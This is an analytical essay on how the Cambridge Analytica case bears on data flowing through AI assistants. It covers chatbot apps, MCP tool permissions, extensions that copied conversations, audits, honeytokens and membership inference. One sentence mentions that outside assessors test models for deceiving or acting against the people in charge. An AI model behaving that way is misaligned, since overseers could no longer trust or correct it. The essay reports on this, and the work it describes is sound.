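| April: end of Partner Categories, through which data companies offered ad targeting on Facebook | None on collection |
| April: a prominent link to each person's list of apps | Would have helped app users remove the app, but only after it had their data |
| July: approval for tools that manage advertising, and less access to public posts | None on collection, though it might have affected later advertising |

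Access to friends' data mattered most, but Facebook had already withdrawn it from most apps in 2015 and had little left to restrict. The most relevant new measure was the stricter approval for access to likes, which extended a rule that had applied to new apps since 2014. The earliest measure in the table came almost three years after GSR's final delivery.

Facebook also added contracts which, according to its changelog for Facebook Login, require companies that build on its platform for other businesses to use the data only to serve the customer they collected it for. This rule limits the purposes for which the contractor can use the data, but not the customer's purposes.

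### Apps inside chatbots

AI assistants can receive or release data through the five steps. When a user links a mailbox through a connector, the mail provider is the data holder and the AI developer is the third party. When another company offers an app inside the assistant, the AI developer is the data holder, and the app may receive parts of the user's conversations.

OpenAI introduced apps of this kind in ChatGPT in October 2025. *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports that the catalogue grew from 122 apps that December to 888 by May 2026. OpenAI reviews each app, but it runs on the developer's own server. A user connects an app once and can then use it in any conversation. The language model decides which app to call and what to send. If a user asks for a flight to Tokyo next Friday, the model can call a connected flight app that the user didn't name, and then have a calendar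 app record the departure.

A Facebook app requested items from a fixed list, whereas a chatbot app's developer describes in words what the app needs, and the model writes a message to fit. Unlike Facebook, the AI developer can inspect what is about to be sent and remove anything the task does not require. But a description such as "the user's request" can cover anything the user has typed, including an illness mentioned in passing. Once the app receives the message, the AI developer has no more control over it than Facebook had over GSR's copy of user data.

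The largest study of the data such apps ask for covers an earlier OpenAI system, the custom versions of ChatGPT known as GPTs. Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, collected 119,274 GPTs in May 2024. Fewer than 5 percent had Actions, which are links to outside servers, but the sample still contained 4,592 different Actions. Developers had to provide a written description of each item of data an Action took. Wu and colleagues used a language model to sort these descriptions into 145 types, and human checks found it was right about 92 percent of the time.

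About half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Among GPTs with Actions, 9.1 percent included an Action that collected passwords, access keys or other credentials, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. In one recipe GPT, the Action that found recipes received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, but this narrow permission did not stop an advertising Action in the same GPT from receiving the whole query, including health details.

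Wu and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the Actions' privacy policies. Only 5.8 percent of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, although nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of it. The figures are based on what developers said they would collect, so they could miss undisclosed collection and may include data that an Action rarely received. They also predate the current app catalogue, and OpenAI's review may have improved matters since. Wu and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's deletion controls might not delete data on the developers' servers.

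Policies often leave out the purpose as well. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) examined the privacy policies of third-party apps for the video service Zoom and found 43,467 statements about collecting data. About 29 percent gave no purpose. The policies of several apps, including AI tools, allowed the developer to derive new information about people's demographics, employment and behaviour. Purpose limitation can do little to restrict profiling if a policy states no purpose, or states one broad enough to include profiling.

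The recipients can be equally hard to identify. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded the network traffic of 20 chatbots and compared it with their privacy policies. Eight of the policies described kinds of recipients without naming the companies that appeared in the traffic. Chaton, SeaArt and Genspark named some recipients but omitted Microsoft Clarity, an analytics service that received the text of conversations. Claude and OpenRouter, by contrast, listed a broad set of the third parties present on their websites.

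Users learn even less from the short labels in app stores. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) contrasts the "no data shared" label on ChatGPT's Android app with OpenAI's privacy policy, which allows sharing with hosting, analytics and support companies. The two might be consistent if the label does not count suppliers as recipients, but a person who read only the label would not learn that these suppliers exist.

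### Tool protocols for agents

Many assistants, including ChatGPT through its apps, use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to find and call tools on other servers. The MCP specification now includes OAuth for protected servers, so developers can restrict access with tokens, much as Facebook did.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 MCP servers that were reachable over the internet and found that 380 (92 percent) lacked OAuth. Most of the servers required no credentials or used a fixed token, and some of those tokens were empty or easy to guess. A server that only reports the weather has little need for a login, but the same audit found 687 tools, across a wider group of 640 servers, that advertised the ability to run commands on the server without authentication. On such a server, there may be no user-granted access for a permission to limit.

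Where permissions do exist, they are often too broad, which can happen even when the developer is honest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete messages. It also describes tools that request more access as they gain features and keep it after those features are removed.

OAuth is also limited when one agent passes work to another. For example, an assistant might ask a specialist travel agent program to find a hotel, and that program might then call a booking tool. According to *AIP* (2026), OAuth can authenticate the last connection but keeps no record of the chain of delegation behind it. The assistant also cannot narrow its own token before handing it on. *AIP* proposes a protocol to fill these gaps alongside OAuth, so its designers have a reason to emphasise them. But the gaps matter for any rule about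 onward transfer, because a mail provider can hardly enforce a promise made to the user if it can't tell which agent is relying on it.

### Browser extensions that copied conversations

A browser extension can bypass the AI developer's permissions because it reads the conversation in the user's own browser. In late 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million users on Chrome, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. The extension inserted a script into the chatbot's page, intercepted the traffic between the page and the chatbot, and sent the prompts and answers to its own servers. Including seven other extensions from the same publisher that contained the same code, the total was over eight million users. Some of them presumably never used a chatbot, so fewer people would have had their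 conversations copied.

The publisher had added the copying in an update on 9 July 2025. Browsers install such updates automatically, so people who had chosen the extension to hide their location had their chats copied without making a new decision. They could stop the copying only by uninstalling the extension. As with Kogan's app, the purpose changed after the access was in place.

New users saw a consent screen that mentioned AI chats but said the extension processed them to protect the user. The privacy policy said the company also disclosed prompts "for marketing analytics purposes" and named BiScience, an affiliated company that Koi describes as a data broker, as a recipient. Google's store bans developers from transferring user data to data brokers. Yet Urban VPN Proxy had a "Featured" badge, which Google gives only after a review, and was still available when Koi published its findings.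 Koi sells tools for detecting such extensions, but its account includes the relevant version and server addresses, and the publisher's policy confirms that it collects AI prompts.

The case was not isolated. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions launched between January and mid-September 2025 and found that 154 of them, nearly 3 percent, were malicious and had not been reported before. Narrower permissions inside ChatGPT or Claude would not have stopped extensions of this kind. The browser maker would have to restrict which pages an extension can read, but many useful extensions, such as translators and password managers, need to read pages.

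### Letting a language model decide

Since people approve most requests and seldom reconsider, a language model might make better decisions on their behalf. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested this with smartphone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* They asked 307 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to write a short statement of their privacy preferences. The participants then made a total of 14,682 decisions about whether 14 popular Android apps should have access to their contacts, calendar, location, photos, camera or microphone. Some requests came with a scenario, for instance that the user had just pressed a button to call a driver.

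Six general models, which had not seen the preference statements, agreed with the majority of participants on 75 to 86 percent of the tasks. All six granted access in each of the six scenarios where an app needed it to do what the user wanted. In six other scenarios, where the request was unnecessary or unrelated to the app's function, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six requests, GPT-4o and Mistral refused five, and Grok and DeepSeek refused three. Participants refused only 55 percent of such requests, perhaps because they trusted well-known apps.

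Adding a person's preference statement raised GPT-4o's agreement with individual decisions only from 66 to 70 percent, and Mistral's from 67 to 70 percent. The effect on individual participants ranged from a gain of 55 percentage points to a loss of 33. Personalisation made Mistral refuse more requests overall, but it also raised the share of unnecessary requests that Mistral granted against the participant's decision from 4.4 to 8.8 percent.

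Agreement with people's own decisions is an imperfect measure because people make mistakes. When Groschupp and colleagues showed participants the model's reasons for decisions that differed from their own, participants accepted the model's decision 49 percent of the time and rejected it 42 percent. They were more willing to accept the model refusing something they had allowed than allowing something they had refused. Some may have deferred to a confident explanation, but the result suggests that a model could catch requests that people approve without thinking.

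For outside apps, the main weakness is the study's assumption that apps do not try to trick the model. Kogan's request to Facebook described the project as psychological research a month before he signed a commercial contract. A model that read only the description could not have discovered the later use. It might well have refused the request anyway, as Facebook's reviewers did, because the survey did not need the data to work. A model can thus easily apply the limit on which data an app may get at every request, and compare the request with the stated purpose, but it cannot check what the developer does afterwards.

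### Reading a mailbox to book a trip

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel for a conference. The dates are in an email from the organiser, the flight times in an airline's confirmation, and an earlier message to a colleague mentions that the user needs a wheelchair-accessible room. The assistant is connected to the user's mailbox and can use a hotel company's booking app.

The broadest permission would let the assistant read, send and delete all mail. In 2018 Google proposed more granular permissions for outside apps, but Balash and colleagues found in September 2021 that popular services such as Dropbox and Zoom still asked users to accept everything or nothing. Read-only access would prevent the assistant from deleting messages or writing to people in the user's name. The mail provider could also restrict it to recent messages or particular senders, or run a search itself and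 give the assistant only the matches. These limits would keep the assistant from seeing old correspondence with a doctor or a bank.

These limits also make the task harder. The organiser may have written from a private address and never used the word "conference", and neither the user nor the assistant may know which message contains the missing detail. The user could select the messages by hand, but then the assistant would save them little work in booking the hotel. A reasonable compromise would be to let the mail provider search the whole mailbox, release a few messages to the assistant, and ask the user before releasing more.

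The permission should also expire once the booking is complete, so that ending it does not depend on the user remembering to review it. In the survey by Balash and colleagues, 79 percent of participants said they rarely or never reviewed the apps connected to their Google accounts, though 95 percent wanted a reminder at least once a year.

None of this deals with the request for an accessible room. The assistant needs that information to make a suitable booking, so a permission that excluded it would prevent the assistant from doing its task. The table separates risks that software can block from risks that depend on what the recipient does later.

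| Possible misuse | What a narrow permission can do | What needs a purpose rule |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant deletes or sends mail | Exclude it with read-only access | Nothing |
| The assistant reads unrelated medical mail | Exclude most of it by sender, date or search | Use of anything released by mistake |
| The AI developer adds the user's disability to a profile | Nothing, because the booking needs the fact | A ban on using it for anything but the booking |
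| The AI developer trains a model on the messages | Nothing, once it has the text | A ban on training with them |
| The booking app receives the entire email | Exclude it by accepting only fixed fields, such as name, dates and room type | Use of whatever the fields contain |
| The hotel company sells the fact to an advertiser | Nothing | A ban on onward transfer |

Even fixed fields don't fully limit what the assistant shares, because hotel forms usually include a box for special requests, and a model could copy much more into it than the hotel needs. The AI developer can check the message before the assistant sends it, but after that the developer has to rely on the hotel company's promise.

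Under a purpose rule, someone must also decide which uses are compatible with the booking. Reminding the user of the check-in time clearly is compatible, and advertising mobility equipment to them clearly is not. Remembering for the next trip that the user needs an accessible room is harder to classify. Many users would welcome it, but the AI developer would have to keep a health-related fact that it obtained for one booking. The assistant could ask separately whether to save that fact, and discard it if the user does not answer.

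The AI developer could build part of this rule into its systems, for instance by marking text from the mailbox so that software keeps it out of memory and training data. But the mail provider could not confirm that the developer had done this. The provider's logs would show that the assistant had read three messages on a certain day, but not whether the developer had kept them.

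## Audits and the detection of misuse

A media inquiry in December 2015 alerted Facebook to the sale of its users' data, seven months after GSR's last delivery. A Massachusetts judge, ruling on a later dispute over Facebook's records, found that the company had not known of the sale before then (Davis, 2020, *Decision and Order Regarding Attorney General's Petition to Compel Compliance*). Yet the third premise of the argument from precedent is that a data holder can detect misuse after releasing the data.

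Facebook told the Massachusetts authorities that it had run an enforcement programme since 2012, using automated signals, manual flags and random sampling to look for misuse. Davis puts the number of apps it acted against in 2017 at about 37,000, while Insurance Journal's *Disclosure Protections May Not Apply to Some Facebook App Records in Healey Probe* (2021) gives 370,000. On either figure Facebook caught many apps, but it missed the one in this case, probably because the misuse took place where Facebook could not look.

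| Check | What the checker can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own certificate | Everything the developer did | Whatever the developer leaves out |
| The data holder's review | Requests through the API, the app's conduct on the platform, answers to questions | Copies on the developer's server, unless the developer allows an inspection |
| An independent assessor | The data holder's documents, staff and procedures | What the data holder does not disclose, and usually the developer's server |
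| Outside measurement | Effects that reach test accounts or the public, such as emails, advertisements and posts | Any use without an outward effect |

The certificate is the weakest of these means of detection, because a developer willing to break a contract can also sign a false statement. But it gives the data holder grounds to act against a developer who refuses to sign or turns out to have lied. Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC requires developers to certify every year that they comply with its policies.

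### What Facebook's records could show

A data holder's best evidence of misuse is its record of API requests. In September 2013 Facebook examined a set of apps to decide whether to withdraw their permissions. According to the Justice Department's complaint against the company (2019), these apps had made hundreds of millions of requests in 30 days, many of them for friends' data. One app had made more than 450 million, about 33 for each of its monthly users. An employee was surprised that Facebook was "giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

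Such a ratio justifies questions but proves little. An app that looked up a few dozen friends for each user, as a birthday calendar might, would produce about the same ratio. Kogan's app would hardly have stood out, since more than 13,000 apps were requesting friends' data every day in 2014. Facebook evidently did not keep the records for long, since it had none left from Kogan's app by 2018.

Facebook also had financial reasons not to act on the violations it saw. The Justice Department alleged that in 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps whose developers spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while only asking bigger spenders to confirm that they needed the data. The complaint also alleged that a developer's financial value to Facebook affected how severely and quickly the company punished violations. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

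Discovery of the misuse also led to little enforcement in Kogan's case. Davis found that between December 2015 and March 2018, Facebook took no action against Cambridge Analytica and its related entities beyond the demand for deletion and the certificates. Facebook kept seeking Cambridge Analytica's business and let it run advertising campaigns for clients until early 2018.

### The App Developer Investigation

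In March 2018 Mark Zuckerberg promised to investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes. He said Facebook would fully audit any app with suspicious activity, ban developers who refused an audit, and tell the people affected by any misuse. Facebook called this the App Developer Investigation and hired a law firm, Gibson Dunn, to design and direct it.

Investigators first chose apps by their number of users and the amount of data they could get. Facebook's lawyers referred to one group of 6,000 apps with many installations. Later the investigators also looked for features that past cases had linked to abuse. An app that raised concern could then go through two examinations:

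- a background check on the developer, to find signs of fraud or connections with other organisations of interest; and
- a technical review of Facebook's usage records, to see whether the app had collected more data than it seemed to need.

Depending on the results, Facebook could question the developer, inspect its operations or ban the app.

The background check might have caught Kogan, because anyone could have found his company, GSR, in the British register while his app's description still ruled out commercial use. The technical review would have been less useful, since it could show what data the app had collected but not what SCL had received.

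By May 2018 Facebook had investigated thousands of apps and suspended about 200. In September 2019, the company's *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation* (Archibong, 2019) reported that it had "addressed" millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands. Court documents unsealed in Massachusetts the same day put the number of suspensions at 69,000, according to WBUR (2020).

The number of suspended apps is a poor measure of misuse. The 69,000 apps belonged to only about 400 developers, and many were test versions that had never opened to the public. Marketing Dive reported that Facebook had suspended most of them because their developers did not cooperate. A developer who did not respond may have had something to hide, or may have abandoned the app years earlier and stopped reading the messages. Archibong wrote that Facebook had so far confirmed no misuse beyond the cases it had already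 made public.

One of those cases involved myPersonality, the app that collected the data set David Stillwell had refused to provide for SCL's project in 2014. Facebook banned the app for sharing data with researchers and companies under weak protections and then refusing an audit. Facebook could punish the refusal, but it still could not see what the recipients had done with the data.

The public could not check the results because Facebook would not name the apps. When the Massachusetts attorney general, Maura Healey, demanded the names, Facebook argued that its records were confidential because lawyers had run the investigation. Judge Davis rejected this argument in January 2020, reasoning that the investigation continued Facebook's ordinary policing of apps and that nobody else knew which ones it had flagged. The state's highest court partly reversed his decision in 2021. According to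 Justia's summary of *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*, the court held that the rule protecting lawyers' preparatory work covered the documents, and sent the case back for a judge to decide which ones contained legal opinion. In June 2023, both sides asked a court to dismiss the dispute (Manganis, 2023, *Mass. AG, Facebook Drop Battle Over App Data For Now*).

### Developers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

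Part of the investigation became public in early 2023, when a court in a different lawsuit unsealed an internal Facebook presentation from September 2018 on its progress. Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who led the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Zuckerberg about the presentation (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2023). They cited nearly 90,000 developers in China, where Facebook has never had permission to operate, more than 42,000 in Russia, and thousands in other places that Facebook classed as high-risk, including Iran and North Korea.

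Press accounts of the same presentation give different numbers of developers. Fung, writing for CNN, reported nearly 87,000 developers in China and only "a handful" in Cuba, Iran and North Korea, while MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over Foreign Developers' Prior Access To Data* reported 2,500 in North Korea alone. The figures for China and Russia are close enough to rely on, but those for Iran and North Korea are not.

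All of these figures count developers who could have obtained data under the old rules. The 42,000 might include a student in Moscow who registered a game and never finished it, but not an intelligence service that used a company in another country. The senators asked whether Facebook had comprehensive logs of how often these developers had used its APIs and what data they had taken. Without such logs, Facebook could identify who had been able to collect data but not who had done so. A Meta spokesperson reportedly replied that the documents did not reflect current practices, which does not answer a question about data that had already left Facebook.

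Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, complains that few people noticed the presentation and that the audit that should have shown whether Cambridge Analytica was an exception "largely disappeared from public view". Meta's lawyers addressed that question in their closing argument at a 2026 trial in New Mexico, which the company lost. They argued that the state had found only one other data breach despite having five years to gather evidence, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

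The argument has some force. State attorneys general can compel a company to produce documents, and private plaintiffs had also been searching Facebook's records. A second sale on the scale of Kogan's would have involved employees, contracts and customers, any of which might have exposed it.

But the number of cases found also depends on how likely each case is to come to light. Investigators would expect to find one case if there were two with a 50 percent chance of discovery each, or 50 with a 2 percent chance each. Journalists exposed Kogan's sale, and a former employee revealed its full extent, so the chance of discovering a quiet transfer is probably low, though nobody has measured it.

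### The assessors under the FTC's orders

Facebook was under outside assessment throughout Kogan's project. A 2012 FTC order required it to maintain a privacy programme and have the programme assessed by an independent professional every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do this. One assessment period, from February 2013 to February 2015, included all four of GSR's survey waves. The next, which ended in February 2017, included GSR's last delivery, the Guardian's report and Facebook's demands for deletion. In its assessment of that second period, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of privacy, as Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018) reported.

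PwC could reach this conclusion because it tested Facebook's procedures, not what had happened to users' data. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) described its programme as nine assertions supported by 61 controls. An assessor checks whether each control works as described. According to the Justice Department, Facebook used an automated tool to check that an app's link to its privacy policy worked, but did not read the policy itself, including the one for Kogan's app. Such a control can pass every test and still miss an app whose policy permits the sale of data.

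PwC also depended on Facebook for information. The Justice Department alleged that Facebook never told PwC that a developer's financial value influenced enforcement. PwC's assessment left out acquired companies that Facebook ran independently, except where they used Facebook's controls. In a letter to Facebook responding to the FTC's questions, PwC called the company "our client". None of this shows that PwC was careless or biased, but an assessor that the company selects and pays has little reason to look beyond what the order requires.

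The FTC replaced the 2012 order with a stricter one in 2020, and its staff approved a consulting firm, Protiviti, as the assessor. Protiviti's first report, which covered October 2020 to April 2021, was much more critical. It found that the main elements of a privacy programme were in place, but that "substantial additional work" was needed. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, issued in 2023, described the problems with third parties as particularly significant, because the same areas had led to the FTC's earlier action. The public version leaves out what those problems were.

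The company's response was more positive. Swift (2021) reported that Michel Protti, a Facebook privacy executive, had told the FTC that the assessment confirmed that the order was a "watershed moment" that led to substantial investment. In its formal reply, Meta (2024) argued that it had addressed all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design. The public version of that reply also omits most of the evidence, so outsiders can't judge how far the weaknesses persisted. The change of assessor still shows that the same kind of check can produce very different results under a more detailed order.

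The FTC also reported that one of Facebook's April 2018 restrictions, which was meant to cut off data to apps a person had stopped using, had partly failed. In some cases Facebook kept supplying the data until June 2020. Facebook could in principle have found this error in its own systems, without access to any developer's server.

Even the stricter order relies on Facebook to find misuse first. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) defines a reportable incident as one in which Facebook "has verified or otherwise confirmed" that a third party has, or probably has, obtained or used the data of at least 500 people in breach of its terms. Facebook therefore has no incident to report if it never discovers the misuse.

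### CanaryTrap

Outside researchers can sometimes detect misuse without anyone's cooperation. Farooqi, Musa and colleagues (2020) did so in *CanaryTrap* with honeytokens, which are pieces of information planted to see who uses them. They chose email addresses because apps commonly request them, marketers value them, and any use may produce a message that the researchers can read. Facebook also let apps request an email address without its review.

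The basic method has four steps:

1. The researchers create a Facebook account and attach an email address that they use nowhere else.
2. They install one app, which obtains the address through Facebook's API.
3. They replace the address with a new one before installing the next app, so that each address belongs to a single app.
4. They monitor the inboxes and flag any message whose sender they cannot match to the app that received the address.

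Changing the address for every app is slow, and Facebook's defences against fake accounts limit how often anyone can do it. Farooqi and colleagues therefore designed a second version that arranges the apps in a grid and uses two Facebook accounts. Each row has its own address on the first account and each column has its own on the second, so every app receives two addresses. If a stranger writes to both, the app where the row and column cross is the likely source. A grid of 32 rows and 32 columns could cover 1,024 apps with 64 addresses instead of 1,024.

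The researchers monitored 1,024 apps for more than a year. Using one address per app, they found that 16 apps (1.6 percent) had shared addresses with senders the researchers could not recognise. The uses included spam and ransomware. The grid identified only nine of those 16, mainly because apps did not behave the same way each time and because the setup had faults, which the researchers considered easy to fix.

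They also used Facebook's "Why Am I Seeing This?" feature to look for advertisers that had targeted the planted addresses, and found nine they didn't recognise. They could not trace these to particular apps, because Facebook does not reveal which address an advertiser used. Facebook could provide that address, since it matches advertisers' lists to accounts.

The 1.6 percent figure covers suspicious cases and is not a reliable rate of misuse. An unfamiliar sender may be the app's parent company, or a criminal who stole the address from an honest developer. Neither channel can detect misuse that never leads to an email or an advertisement. Kogan's project mostly involved such misuse, since GSR could score and match people without writing to them. A planted account would not have matched a real voter, so GSR would probably have discarded it.

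The researchers also asked the developers to delete the data. The developers of 48 percent of the apps did not respond, and a few confirmed the deletion but kept using the data. A user would have no way to notice this with real data, but the researchers could detect it with planted addresses.

### Tracing information operations through their apps

Public posts are another source of evidence. Each tweet carried the name of the app that had posted it until Twitter, now X, removed the information. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, used these names to study 43 influence campaigns that Twitter had taken down between 2018 and 2021. They found 3,877 apps and, after excluding general-purpose apps and those with very little activity, were left with 496, which had posted about 21 million tweets from 8,597 accounts.

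In one analysis, Pote and colleagues linked apps whose names began with the same characters. This produced 41 groups containing 203 apps, and they examined the ten largest by hand. The largest group consisted of 48 apps named "erased" followed by a number, which appeared across 12 campaigns. They think an outside service probably rented out access to Twitter's API, though they could not confirm this because the apps no longer exist. The shared name is weak evidence on its own, since "erased" might be a label for deleted apps. The stronger evidence is that single apps appeared in several campaigns, one of them in 11.

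Another group contained 33 apps from RoundYearFun, a family of online games. Users had complained that the games acted on their accounts without asking. Pote and colleagues connected a test account to one of the games, which used it to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts without notifying the account holder. The game clearly abused its permission, and anyone could reproduce the test because the misuse took place on the platform. Other apps imitated official names, for instance by replacing a Latin "O" with an identical-looking Greek letter.

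Adding app names to an existing method for detecting coordinated accounts gave a "modest but consistent" improvement. The study covers apps that posted content, so it cannot show how often apps sold data. It does show how much outsiders could learn from one small public field. They can no longer do this with current tweets, because X has removed the field and made research access to its API extremely expensive.

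### How the closures affected researchers

Facebook's 2018 restrictions had a similar drawback. Academics had used the same interfaces as commercial developers to collect public posts, pages and group discussions, so limits meant to prevent another Cambridge Analytica also made it harder to study political advertising and manipulation. Farooqi and colleagues point out that independent researchers lack Facebook's access logs and face strict limits on automated collection. These measures protect users from bulk copying of their profiles but also shield the company from scrutiny.

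Restoring the old access for academics would not be sensible, because Kogan was an academic and the collection started with his research app. Any access for researchers needs a check on who they are and what they intend to do.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes this approach. It lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data that the largest online platforms hold, if the data would help them study systemic risks such as harm to elections. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The procedure for non-public data has operated since October 2025 and could in principle give a researcher API logs that a platform would never publish. But it doesn't cover the developer's records, so a researcher would face the same limit as Facebook's own reviewers.

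Alternatively, users can request a copy of their own data, a right they have under EU data protection law, and donate it to researchers. The company then cannot choose which studies get the data. Facebook's copies can include the apps a person has connected and the advertisers that uploaded a contact list with that person on it, which resembles the advertising channel in CanaryTrap. Volunteers are seldom typical users, though, and few would notice if the company left something out. A donated file may also contain messages from friends who never agreed to join a study, so researchers should remove other people's data before the file leaves the volunteer's computer.

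### Testing whether a model learned from particular data

Unlike GSR's scoring, training an AI model on someone's conversations leaves evidence in the model itself. A person can test for it by planting a record in their conversations, much as CanaryTrap planted email addresses.

Suppose a user writes 1,000 nonsense sentences of the same form, each with a different random code. The user picks one at random, puts it in a chatbot conversation for which training is switched off, and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the user measures how probable the model finds each sentence. If the developer did not train on the conversation, the planted sentence has no advantage, and the chance that it ranks among the top r of N sentences is:

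r / N

The chance that the planted sentence comes first by luck is therefore 1 in 1,000. If the user plants two sentences from separate sets of 1,000, the chance that both rank in the top ten by luck is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. These false-alarm rates follow from the random choice and do not depend on how the model works.

The rate of missed cases is much harder to control, because a large model may not memorise a sentence it sees only once, and developers often filter out text that looks like nonsense. Many developers also do not let customers see the probability a model assigns to a given sentence. The user could instead type the start of the sentence and see whether the model completes it. If the code has nine random digits, a correct completion is almost conclusive evidence that the model was trained on the sentence, since a guess would succeed once in a billion attempts. A failure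 is very weak evidence that it was not.

Most people will want to know whether a model was trained on records they never planted, such as old emails. A test for this, called membership inference, relies on a model's tendency to predict text from its training data slightly better than other text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest known versions on models with up to a billion parameters. They trained many comparison models, some with a given record and some without it, to measure the record's effect.

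Given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the test would identify the one from the training data less than 70 percent of the time in practical settings, which is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. For many individual records, the result depended so much on randomness in training that it was no better than a coin flip. An ordinary user could not train the comparison models the test needs.

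Even with a low false-alarm rate, such a test can be wrong about most of the records it flags if few of the records tested were in the training data. If a developer trained on 100 of 10,000 emails, a test that catches 10 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would produce 10 correct flags and 99 false ones, so more than nine in ten accusations would be wrong.

The false-alarm rate is hard to estimate because doing so requires similar records that the developer certainly did not use. The obvious candidates are newer records, but a test may then only be distinguishing old text from new. Zhang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that such tests do not give sound evidence about a real model, but that planting randomly chosen records can. This seems right, so anyone who wants proof has to plant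 such records before the developer collects the data.

Even a positive result would not show how the data reached the developer. A sentence planted in one chatbot could turn up in another company's model because a browser extension had copied and sold the conversation. Planting a different sentence in each service and connector would narrow down the source. No test of a model would reveal a profile that a company keeps in an ordinary database.

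### Assessors at AI developers

Outside assessors such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now work inside some AI developers. Their published work mostly concerns dangerous behaviour by the models, such as deceiving or acting against the people in charge. They may see users' conversations, but looking for dangerous behaviour is different from checking whether a developer used a person's mailbox only to do what that person asked, or what a partner did with the messages it received. Their presence is therefore not evidence that anyone outside the company is auditing the use of personal data.

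An assessor for user data would need different evidence. To check what goes into training, it would have to trace a sample of conversations from storage to the training sets, including some from users who had refused training. To check apps and connectors, it would need logs of what the assistant sent to each partner. It could also plant records in test accounts with the developer's help, which would avoid the restrictions that slowed down CanaryTrap. It should also see every exception the developer has granted to a valuable partner, since Facebook allegedly did not tell its assessor about such exceptions. The assessor could make all of these checks on the developer's own systems, but on a partner's server it could inspect only what the partner's contract with the developer allowed.

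## Deleting data, derived data and trained models

When Facebook learned of the sale in December 2015, it told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete what they had. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that deletion can undo the misuse. Whether it can depends on what the recipient deletes, because SCL had three kinds of material by then:

- raw records, such as names, birth dates and page likes;
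- scores about individuals, such as an estimate of how neurotic a particular voter was; and
- models, the formulas that turn page likes into scores and also work on people who were not in the original data.

### What remains after the records are gone

Suppose a researcher gives four people a survey that scores openness from 0 to 100. The researcher also records whether each person likes two Facebook pages, one for a poetry magazine and one for a motor-racing team.

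| App user | Likes the poetry magazine | Likes the racing team | Survey score | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | No | No | 48 | 50 |
| Ben | Yes | No | 64 | 62 |
| Carla | No | Yes | 46 | 44 |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | 54 | 56 |

A linear model estimates openness by adding up a weight for each page. Here p is 1 for someone who likes the poetry magazine and 0 for anyone else, and r does the same for the racing team. The weights that minimise the squared differences between estimates and survey scores give:

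estimated openness = 50 + 12p - 6r

Now the researcher deletes the table and every backup. The numbers 50, 12 and -6 remain. They contain no names or survey answers, but anyone who has them can score a fifth person who never took the survey. If she likes the poetry magazine and not the racing team, her estimate is 62. That estimate may be poor, but the deletion has not made it any less accurate. Deleting the scores as well would achieve little, since the model can compute them again for anyone whose page likes are known.

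A model of this kind is also easy to keep. SCL's 2015 inventory listed ten psychographic data points per person. A linear model that predicted ten traits from the inventory's 570 data points on likes would need 5,710 numbers, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

SCL's derived data may have covered people whom Kogan's app never reached. The ICO found that SCL used machine learning on the data of 30 million voters to predict partisanship and other attitudes, then applied the new scores to everyone in its database. SCL's voter files covered 160 million people. Deleting the 30 million Facebook records would not have removed anyone else's scores.

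### The certificates Facebook accepted

In 2015, the Facebook employee handling the matter told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the personality scores, and told Kogan to delete everything his app had collected. The demand therefore covered some derived data, but the SEC's account does not mention models. Cambridge Analytica soon replied that it had deleted the data. Kogan provided a formal certificate in June 2016, attached to a settlement with Facebook. Cambridge Analytica provided its own in April 2017, almost 16 months after the demand. According to Grewal, Wylie also certified that he had destroyed his copy.

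By June 2016 Facebook knew that the first assurances were unreliable, because Kogan's certificate contradicted what he and Cambridge Analytica had said in December about the data they had exchanged. Facebook had another warning that autumn, when, according to the SEC, some of its political advertising staff knew that Cambridge Analytica was naming its advertising audiences by personality trait. These names do not prove that Cambridge Analytica still had GSR's scores, since it could have used its own surveys. But if it had deleted all the scores, it would have needed another source, and Facebook could have asked what that source was.

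Nix signed the April 2017 certificate on behalf of SCL. It stated that all the Facebook data from the app had been "permanently deleted and destroyed", including from backup storage. The passage the ICO quotes refers to data the app had gathered and does not mention models.

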